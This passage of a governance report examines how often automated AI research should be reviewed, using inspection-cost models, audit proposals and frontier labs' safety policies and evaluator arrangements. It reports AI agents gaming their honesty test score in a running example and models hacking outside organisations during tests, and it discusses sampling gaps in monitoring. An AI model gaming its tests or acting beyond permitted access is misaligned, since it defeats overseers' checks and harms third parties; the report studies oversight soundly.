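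The estimates would be more reliable if people outside the programme took a random sample of tasks and estimated how long each would take a skilled researcher, before seeing how long the agents took. A person could occasionally do one of the tasks to test the estimates. Estimating would be harder for work that no person would attempt, such as trying 10,000 versions of the same experiment. Counting each version as a day of human work would make the total absurdly large, but counting only the idea behind them would ignore most of what the agents did.

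Even a perfect estimate would measure the amount of work, not how much depends on it. A month spent tidying old code would count the same as a month spent changing the system that monitors the agents. An organisation could give sensitive work more weight, for example by counting a month on the monitoring system as three. Someone would then have to decide which work is sensitive, and agents can move from one kind of work to the other without anyone updating the weights.

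## How long can a research programme run between reviews?

Once an organisation has chosen whether to count months, experiments or confirmed findings, it must decide how many to allow between reviews. The best interval balances the resources a review takes against the harm from finding a mistake late.

Engineers face the same problem with equipment whose faults show up only when someone looks. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a mathematical treatment of when to inspect such equipment. In 1974, John Young derived a rule for how often a long computer job should save its progress, given that each save takes time but limits the work lost in a crash. Young's rule applies to research reviews with little change.

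### A simple inspection model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real company. Suppose that a review costs c and takes place every T months, so that reviewing costs c/T a month. Mistakes arise at a rate of m a month. Each one does damage worth h a month until the next review, when people find it and fix it. A mistake is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The total cost per month is

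c/T + m × h × T/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2c / (m × h))

For example, suppose a review takes 45 working days of staff time, or nine people for a week. Suppose also that a serious mistake arises every two months and wastes 20 working days of research for each month it lasts. The best interval is then three months, with reviews taking 15 working days a month and mistakes wasting another 15.

In this model, the best interval is the one at which a typical review takes as much time as the mistakes it uncovers have wasted. An organisation can use this to check its own interval. If a typical review takes 45 days and uncovers mistakes that have wasted 180 days, the interval is too long, and the formula implies halving it. The check errs towards long intervals because the organisation can't count the time wasted by mistakes its reviewers miss.

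Reviewing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. An organisation can therefore choose a reasonable interval even if it has just a rough idea of how often its research goes wrong.

### Three weeks or six

If research runs s times faster and agents make as many mistakes per experiment as before, mistakes arise s times as often. How much the interval between reviews should shrink then depends on the kind of damage the mistakes do.

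Some mistakes waste the work that follows them. Once the agents in the honesty example start to exploit the quirks of their test, later experiments that rely on the score are worth little. Agents that work four times as fast waste four times as much research each month. Both m and h grow with s, so the best interval shrinks as 1/s. At four times the speed, a three-month interval becomes about three weeks. The amount of research between reviews stays the same, which supports timing reviews by progress.

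Other mistakes do harm at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the agents work. For example, if the company has already used the flawed honesty method in a model it sells, the harm each month depends on how many customers rely on the model's answers. Only m grows with s, so the best interval shrinks as 1/√s. At four times the speed, it is about six and a half weeks.

The right interval also depends on the value of the wasted work. If agents run four times as many experiments and each costs a quarter as much, a mistake wastes no more money per month than before. An organisation that cared only about its budget would review every six and a half weeks. But one that needed the results urgently would lose four times as much research per month, so three weeks would suit it better.

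The table shows how both intervals change with speed, starting from a best interval of 13 weeks. It also shows how much an organisation would lose by keeping its old quarterly schedule.

| Speed of research | Best interval if damage grows with speed | Extra cost of staying quarterly | Best interval if monthly damage is fixed | Extra cost of staying quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 13 weeks | none | 13 weeks | none |
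| 2x | 6.5 weeks | 25% | 9.2 weeks | 6% |
| 4x | 3.3 weeks | 113% | 6.5 weeks | 25% |
| 12x | 1.1 weeks | 504% | 3.8 weeks | 88% |

METR estimates a speed-up of close to 2x at Anthropic. A quarterly review schedule that was right before the speed-up is still tolerable at that pace, but it would be a serious mistake at 12x, the speed-up that some of Anthropic's staff reported for their own work.

An organisation does not need to know its pace precisely to use the model. If a company planned for METR's estimate of 1.9, its costs would be at most 11% higher than necessary for any true figure between 1.3 and 3. It also does not need to know exactly what kind of damage to expect. At four times the old speed, reviewing about once a month costs only 6% more than reviewing at the best interval for either kind of damage.

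The model's best interval is more sensitive to the quality of reviews. It is three months if each review catches every mistake. If a review catches only half of them, the average mistake lasts for one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls to about seven and a half weeks.

Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which sets out a way of building software around AI agents, warns that people review less well when they face too many approval requests or have too little time for each. Anthropic's experience with rushed tests in 2024 is consistent with this. In the model, halving the length of reviews and holding them twice as often helps only if the shorter reviews still catch at least two thirds of the mistakes. This threshold is optimistic because the calculation treats every review as a fresh chance to notice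 a mistake, while reviewers who repeat the same quick procedure will tend to miss the same things.

Some review intervals grow without anyone deciding to lengthen them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where people check agents' work at set points in a task, and where tasks range from short exchanges to runs of a day or more. Agents do more between checks on longer tasks, so as they become able to work alone for longer, people at such a lab would check them less often. Under the model, however, faster research should be checked more often.

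### More research than people can read

Reviewers also have to read the work before they can judge it. Call the amount of research that the programme used to do in a month one unit, and let each unit take r to read. If c now covers everything except the reading, the staff time needed each month is

c/T + r × s

A longer interval reduces c/T but leaves r × s unchanged. However rarely people meet, the reading accumulates at the same rate.

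Suppose each unit takes 10 working days to read and five reviewers have a total of 100 working days a month. At the original speed, they need 10 days a month for reading and 15 for quarterly reviews. At four times the speed, with a review about every three weeks, they need 40 days for reading and 60 for reviews, which is all the time they have. At ten times the speed, reading alone takes all 100 days. Beyond that point, the reviewers have to rely on samples or summaries, whatever the review interval.

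*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the demand for oversight from the capacity to provide it. Automated researchers can work faster than people, so in the same time they produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If each line still took as long to read, reading all of it would take eight times as many hours.

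The largest AI companies stopped reading everything their agents produce some time ago. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that people there review at most about one in a million of its agents' activities. At OpenAI, monitors send between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the coding agents' sessions for review. These figures cover monitoring for misconduct and exclude what researchers read in their ordinary work. Researchers may be reading less there too. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

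Summaries could raise the limit. If agents wrote summaries that took a tenth of the time to read, the five reviewers could keep up with research at 40 times the old speed and still have 60 days a month between them for reviews. However, the reviewers would then be judging the agents' own account of the work.

### A company that doubled its code changes

Software development offers some evidence of what people do when they have too much to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed within a year. The company provided records of 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting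 to use it, adjusting for trends among colleagues whose use had not changed.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5x to AI under their stricter comparison. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code. The number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

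| What happened to a code change | Share before | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, roughly nine times as many changes as before reached the end of the process without any human review. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two thirds, but mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many without comment.

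This fits the model's prediction for reviewers who have reached the limit of what they can read closely. The company gave more of the work to automated review instead of slowing down to let them catch up, and people approved much of the rest without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records cannot show this.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A manager could reasonably go further and conclude that the company had previously read more code than it needed to, but the study's measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

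The study cannot show whether the company was building the right things. A feature that no customer wanted could pass every check, and the researchers acknowledge that their data do not show the value of the added code. The records also leave out design work and meetings, so managers may have spent as long as ever on the company's direction while engineers read less code. The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limit on spending on the tools. Developers also chose when to start using them.

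The company's overload stayed hidden because it measured success by completed changes, and that number kept rising as close reading became rarer. A research organisation that counted completed direction reviews could make the same mistake. It might hold every review on time while the people attending knew less and less about the work.

Automated review may not remove the difficulty of handling more AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that it does. The finding rests on correlations, and interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they are already overloaded. AI review also gives people more to read, since 89% of respondents check whether the AI's comments are valid.

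Research may get less help from these tools than other work does. At the lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the AI reviewer mainly covers infrastructure and code close to the finished product. Research code enters the main codebase less consistently, so the AI reviewer checks less of it.

### Checking a sample

People who cannot read everything can still read a random sample closely, and the sample does not have to grow with the amount of research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits based on this idea. This may be the closest published proposal to a review schedule for automated research, although the audits test whether people understand the work, not whether it is worth doing.

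In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice where the people responsible explain the work without help from AI. The team has to show that it understood the design, decisions and results when it approved them, rather than learning them just before the meeting.

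If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no other published scheme that makes the development of frontier AI depend on people showing that they understand it.

If the people responsible do not understand a fraction f of the research, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one part they do not understand. When f is 25%, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance. When f is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The proposal suggests a limit of about 90 minutes per meeting, so 17 audits would take up to about 25 hours of meetings a quarter. The auditors would also need time to prepare by reading the code, the results and the records of decisions.

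Audits could also affect work that the auditors never examine. In experiments by other researchers, people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues expect staff who know that an audit is possible to try harder to understand what their agents produce.

Faster research weakens the scheme because more work gets done before the audits detect a problem. Seventeen audits every three months would be just as likely as before to reveal that people had stopped understanding a quarter of the work. But at four times the old speed, the company would do what used to be a year's research in those three months. To detect the problem after the same amount of research, the auditors would have to do 17 audits about every three weeks. Their workload would then grow in proportion to s, as it would if they read everything.

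Random samples are also poor at finding rare events. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs in July 2026 and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each attack took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the attacks. Sampling works for widespread problems, such as a team that no longer follows its own experiments. Rare problems require monitors that search everything, along with limits on the damage a single mistake can do.

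In the honesty example, an audit might well reveal the problem, because the auditors would ask why the score had jumped and a team that had not investigated would struggle to answer. To turn the audit into a direction review, an organisation would need to add a discussion of the programme's purpose.

Other proposals for automated research tie their requirements to events instead of a schedule. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. It also recommends that, if rapid autonomous improvement to dangerous levels becomes possible, developers have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

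Bodkin and colleagues also describe other researchers' suggestion that companies look back at past defects and record how often they arose, how serious they were and how long they took to discover. This would help to set an interval, because the inspection model needs similar numbers. The data would be available late, but an organisation could revise its interval after each round.

### Limits that hold until the next review

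The inspection model is based on average costs, so it suits mistakes that an organisation can tolerate occasionally but is a poor guide to irreversible ones. A research programme has no measurable safety buffer against these, but an organisation can limit what the programme may do before the next human review.

Compute is the easiest thing to limit. A programme might receive as much compute as it used to need for three months, then stop for review when that runs out. If its agents work four times as fast and use compute in proportion, the next review will come after about three weeks. This limit has the same weaknesses as using compute as a clock.

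*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, proposes company-wide limits on computing. One option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures.

The group designed these limits to slow AI development, not to set review intervals. But it points out that with a constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, although the time would be more valuable later. A research programme's allowance could have the same fault, which is a reason to tighten it as the programme's agents become more capable.

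An organisation can also reserve certain steps for people. Agents might be free to run and repeat experiments but not to publish a model's weights, delete the data behind a result or act on computers outside the company. Someone has to draw up the list in advance, and working barriers have to enforce it, because a written rule cannot by itself block an internet connection left open by mistake. Meta said that a misconfiguration had given its model internet access during a security test in which, as KTVU reports, the model hacked another company.

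Training a successor model should have its own limit, because it can make a local mistake last. Bodkin and colleagues point out that once flaws from automated research reach a trained model, the company may never detect them, and removing them is expensive because the model has to be trained again. The agents working on honesty could keep experimenting with small models for months, but the company would not use their method in its next main model until reviewers had confirmed that the honesty test still measured honesty.

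Such limits allow longer intervals between reviews. In the inspection model, cutting the monthly damage from each mistake to a quarter doubles the best interval. At four times the old speed, that would restore a three-month interval if the damage does not depend on speed. If it does, the interval would rise from about three weeks to six and a half. An organisation that is short of reviewers may therefore do better to restrict what its agents can do unsupervised than to hold hurried reviews every few weeks.

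### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic announced two limits on its own development on 30 November 2026. One is that after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is an experiment that the company may extend, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through this stage of AI development safely, but that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

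Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike the 14-day wait, which limits which models can help develop a successor, the delay postpones the successor's training.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much these measures would delay AI progress. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI greatly accelerates its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates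 the effect.

The training delay has so little effect partly because other research continues in the meantime. That is disappointing for people who want to slow AI down, such as Lifland, but it makes time for review easier to justify. On this estimate, a company could spend six weeks examining research before using it in a new model and lose only a few days of progress. The delay could matter more commercially. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

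Neither measure is a direction review, and a company could let 14 days pass without anyone looking at its research. Another Anthropic practice comes closer. Mathur reports that before the company uses significant algorithmic advances in training, it assesses whether they are safe and whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting models. Like a limit on successors, this puts a check between a research result and the next model.

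Two weeks might be enough to decide how much freedom to give a more capable agent, but METR needed eleven weeks to investigate research at Anthropic. Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Ninety days would be enough for an investigation as long as METR's. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and he stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

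When research accelerates, more of it goes unreviewed within a fixed review interval. A fixed wait has the advantage of holding research back more, because a two-week-old model is then further behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, and expects this rule to have its largest effect if progress becomes very fast.

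Anthropic's 14-day wait does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared a model for internal use. The agents in the honesty example would be exempt, so they could switch to a more capable model at once and pursue their meaningless score faster. The exemption makes sense if safety research needs to catch up with capabilities, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, so a company would often have to decide whether a programme is exempt. Either way, the honesty programme would still need its own limits and its own next review date.

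## Who sets the schedule and whether it holds

A review date constrains a programme only if the people running it cannot freely move the date. Developers set the intervals in their own frameworks and can change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to publish every change before it took effect, but its current policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

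Anthropic also changes the policy often. It made four revisions between its first Risk Report, in February 2026, and its second, in August. At least one was mostly clarifications. Another, adopted 37 days before the second report came out, allowed that report to describe the company as of an earlier date.

Some people who follow these revisions think developers learned from experience that rigid rules led to poor work, while others think developers dropped their commitments once keeping them became inconvenient.

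### The case that developers learned

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed much more than the timing of assessments. It dropped the company's core commitment not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks at an acceptable level, which had implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had repeated that commitment sixteen months earlier.

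Anthropic said it had expected capability thresholds to create agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous, but its models had approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

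The company's other two reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it mainly as a correction of design mistakes. He argued that a rigid commitment helps only if the people writing it can predict the future well enough to choose the right commitment. Otherwise, it takes staff away from more important safety work and encourages them to satisfy the wording of a rule they think is unreasonable. He now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he had begun pushing for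 this revision a year earlier.

Karnofsky also worried about the old policy's effect on risk assessments. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, so staff were under great pressure to find that it had not. He did not think their judgements had been unreasonable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments the company would not keep.

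This argument concerns only the consequences of a finding. If an unfavourable review of a programme's direction automatically ended the programme, reviewers might hesitate to give one, however often they met. An organisation can avoid this by fixing the date of the review and leaving the response open. Anthropic's new policy does something similar. It requires a Risk Report at least every six months but leaves the company much freer in how it responds to the risks it reports.

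### The case that commitments gave way

An early dispute was over the word "routinely" in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which said the company would routinely check whether a full assessment was due under its 4x and six-month triggers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was weaker than promising a full assessment at least every six months.

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the two promises were the same. The post's author disagreed and gave an example. Suppose the company checks every two months. At five and a half months, it finds that no assessment is due. It next checks at seven and a half months, so it starts the assessment six weeks late.

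If checks come every p months, an assessment can start almost p months after the deadline. The policy gave no value for p, so six months was not a firm limit. The author did not expect Anthropic to exploit this gap and was mainly annoyed that outsiders could not tell exactly what the company had promised.

Another commenter defended part of the change. The 2023 policy seemed to require evaluators to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, which is hard to plan for when nobody knows how long a round will take. This may be why Anthropic missed its deadline by three days. A deadline for starting each round gives evaluators time to finish properly, but an organisation then needs a second deadline to keep the work from dragging on.

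The February 2026 rewrite drew broader criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He credited the company for admitting the change in advance, which he thought much better than quietly altering the policy just before a release. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, another critic, who thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

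Mowshowitz objected to the new schedule as well. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called three to six months a long time when new models came out every two months. At that rate, Anthropic could release three models between reports. Anthropic must also publish separate analyses for significantly more capable models, which partly addresses this objection. However, he also expected external reviews to arrive too late.

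OpenAI similarly weakened its commitment to outside review. In 2023, it promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored this promise, and its 2025 framework provides for outside review only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. The post calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

### Telling the two explanations apart

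Most of these facts fit both explanations. After missing a deadline, a company might lengthen the interval because it learned that good tests take longer, or because the deadline was a nuisance. Either way, it would probably call the old rule too rigid.

Anthropic gave its evaluators more time in October 2024. Better tests after that would support the view that the company had learned, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic did deeper work, including the laboratory trial and a detailed report on its safeguards in May 2025, but did not attribute either to the longer interval.

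Some of Anthropic's evidence was still weak 19 months after the evaluation interval changed. In May 2026, METR criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess automated research. METR was well placed to judge because its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But a survey about research productivity is little evidence of whether the tests for biological weapons had improved. Nobody has published a comparison of the same kind of test before and after the interval changed.

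Fixed intervals may not have been the main cause of hurried testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI had rushed evaluations to avoid delaying a release. A launch date can put as much pressure on evaluators as a date in a safety policy, so removing the fixed interval might not give them more time.

The timing of the revisions is ambiguous too. Anthropic rewrote its policy before its models reached the higher thresholds, which is consistent with planning ahead. But its leaders thought the models could well reach those thresholds within two years, so the old commitments were also about to become burdensome.

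Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish regular reports, cover some of its internal models and explain past decisions. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would not have added these. But Anthropic also gave up the commitment most likely to stop its work. This suggests that it learned from experience but found it much easier to accept lessons that called for more disclosure than lessons that could require it to pause.

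Anthropic does sometimes accept large setbacks for the sake of safety. In October 2026, thezvi reproduced a reply by Dario Amodei to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the rewrite among other decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. But Anthropic decided on that delay at the time, so we can't conclude from it that the company would keep to an inconvenient date set years in advance.

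Anthropic's third Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. It will be the first since the company's stock-market listing, so bad news could affect its share price. If Anthropic publishes on time and includes unwelcome findings, sceptics will have less reason to think it keeps to its schedule only when that is convenient.

### What outsiders can do about a schedule

After the argument over "routinely", the 2024 post's author came to agree that Anthropic should not promise specific safeguards too far ahead, because nobody yet knew which would matter most. But the author thought a strong version of a more flexible policy required external auditing. An Anthropic employee said he knew of no organisation able to audit the company. A METR employee replied that companies' willingness to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity.

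Anthropic's current policy includes several kinds of outside checks. In one, the company commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late, but possibly not until many months afterward. The reviewer does not judge whether the company's conclusions were right, and would not object to a missed deadline if Anthropic had changed it first, because the review checks compliance with the current rules.

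The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. If it asks for an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, Anthropic must arrange one with reviewers the trust approves. But the review can be private, and it covers a report Anthropic has already written. The policy does not let the trust demand a new report before the next one is due. The board also only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, although the trust's role in electing directors should make the board reluctant to ignore it.

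External reviewers usually comment after the company has made its decision. Anthropic's chief executive has already approved a report when the company sends it to reviewers, within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust. Anthropic hopes to move external review earlier. Comments at this stage can still lead to changes. METR (2026) took 29 days to publish its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and added a second review covering changes it expected the company to make.

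METR's position became much stronger in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

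With this access, METR should be able to look into a problem without waiting for the next Risk Report. The terms CNA describes cover what METR can see and publish, but do not let it require Anthropic to conduct a review or delay a project. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

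OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

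The agreements set out what the assessors examine and, in at least two cases, for how long. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. If a research programme went wrong in the fifth month, neither team would be there to see it unless OpenAI had extended its agreement.

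thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Employees may also find it hard to bring a concern to these assessors. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can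 ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

| Outsider | Can it call a review? | What can it publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reviewer of Anthropic's procedures | No, Anthropic commissions the review | Not specified |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, but only of a Risk Report | It can ask for a public or private review |
| METR at Anthropic | It can investigate, but has no reported power to make Anthropic hold a review | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
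| SecureBio at Anthropic | No, it examines an agreed subject | What Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, they work within agreed limits | Their findings, with redactions and possible delays |

Outsiders can also make it harder for a company to schedule an evaluation for when it will look best. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, so a company that wanted a different date would have stood out. But the companies took part voluntarily, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them.

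### Calling a direction review early

An organisation that automates its research could give more people the power to call a review. Researchers on a programme are likely to notice trouble first, but someone outside it has less to lose by reporting it. Those with this power might include everyone on the team, a senior person who does not report to the team's leader, and an outside reviewer with regular access to the work.

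A researcher who suspects that their score has become meaningless needs a way to ask for a review without accusing anyone of misconduct. Existing complaint channels would not be enough. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, but the agents in the honesty example have not breached anything.

People might call too many reviews, but an organisation can limit the staff time this takes by starting with a short check. In the earlier inspection model, a full review took 45 working days of staff time and a serious mistake wasted 20 working days a month. Suppose a researcher suspects a mistake two months before the next scheduled review. If the researcher is right, finding it now would save 40 working days. A five-day check that would reliably find the mistake is worth doing if the chance that the researcher is right exceeds 5/40, or one in eight.

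If agents work four times as fast and waste four times as much, finding the mistake would save 160 days, so the same check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. Organisations should therefore investigate weaker suspicions as research speeds up.

### Postponing one

Postponing a review should be harder than calling one, because the people who most want a delay are often those whose work is under review. But some delays are useful. Anthropic's evaluators improved their tests during the three extra days in 2024, which a ban on delays would have prevented. A programme's leader might therefore be allowed to postpone a review by up to a week, while a longer delay would need approval from someone with no stake in the programme.

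Anthropic already requires wider approval for one argument that might be too convenient for it, the claim that competitors pose similar risks anyway. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on that claim, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

A delayed review should not give the programme extra freedom. If agents have a computing allowance to last until the next review, a delay should not increase it, and the company should keep their methods out of its next main model until the review takes place. This gives the leader a reason to hold the review soon.

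When a review is late, the reviews after it should keep their original dates. Suppose each quarterly review is three weeks late and the next 13-week interval is counted from the late review. Reviews then happen every 16 weeks, or 3.25 times a year instead of four, although nobody decided to hold them less often.

An organisation could apply the same principle to changes in the schedule, letting people lengthen an interval but making the change take effect only after the next review. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have adopted its 30-day allowance in July 2026, but the allowance would have first applied to the third Risk Report instead of the one due in August.

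Every postponement should be recorded in writing before the original date passes, and the record should go to someone outside the programme. The record should state who asked for the delay, who approved it, the reason, the new date, and what the agents may do in the meantime. It should also preserve the evidence available on the original date. Anthropic published an account of its three-day delay, so outsiders can debate whether the company drew the right lesson from it.

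For example, the leader of the honesty programme might ask to delay the review by two weeks because the score is rising quickly and the agents are partway through a promising series of experiments. The reviewers could later compare the main and hidden test scores from the original date with the latest ones to see whether the extra two weeks had made the model more honest. They could also check whether the same leader had given the same reason for the last delay.
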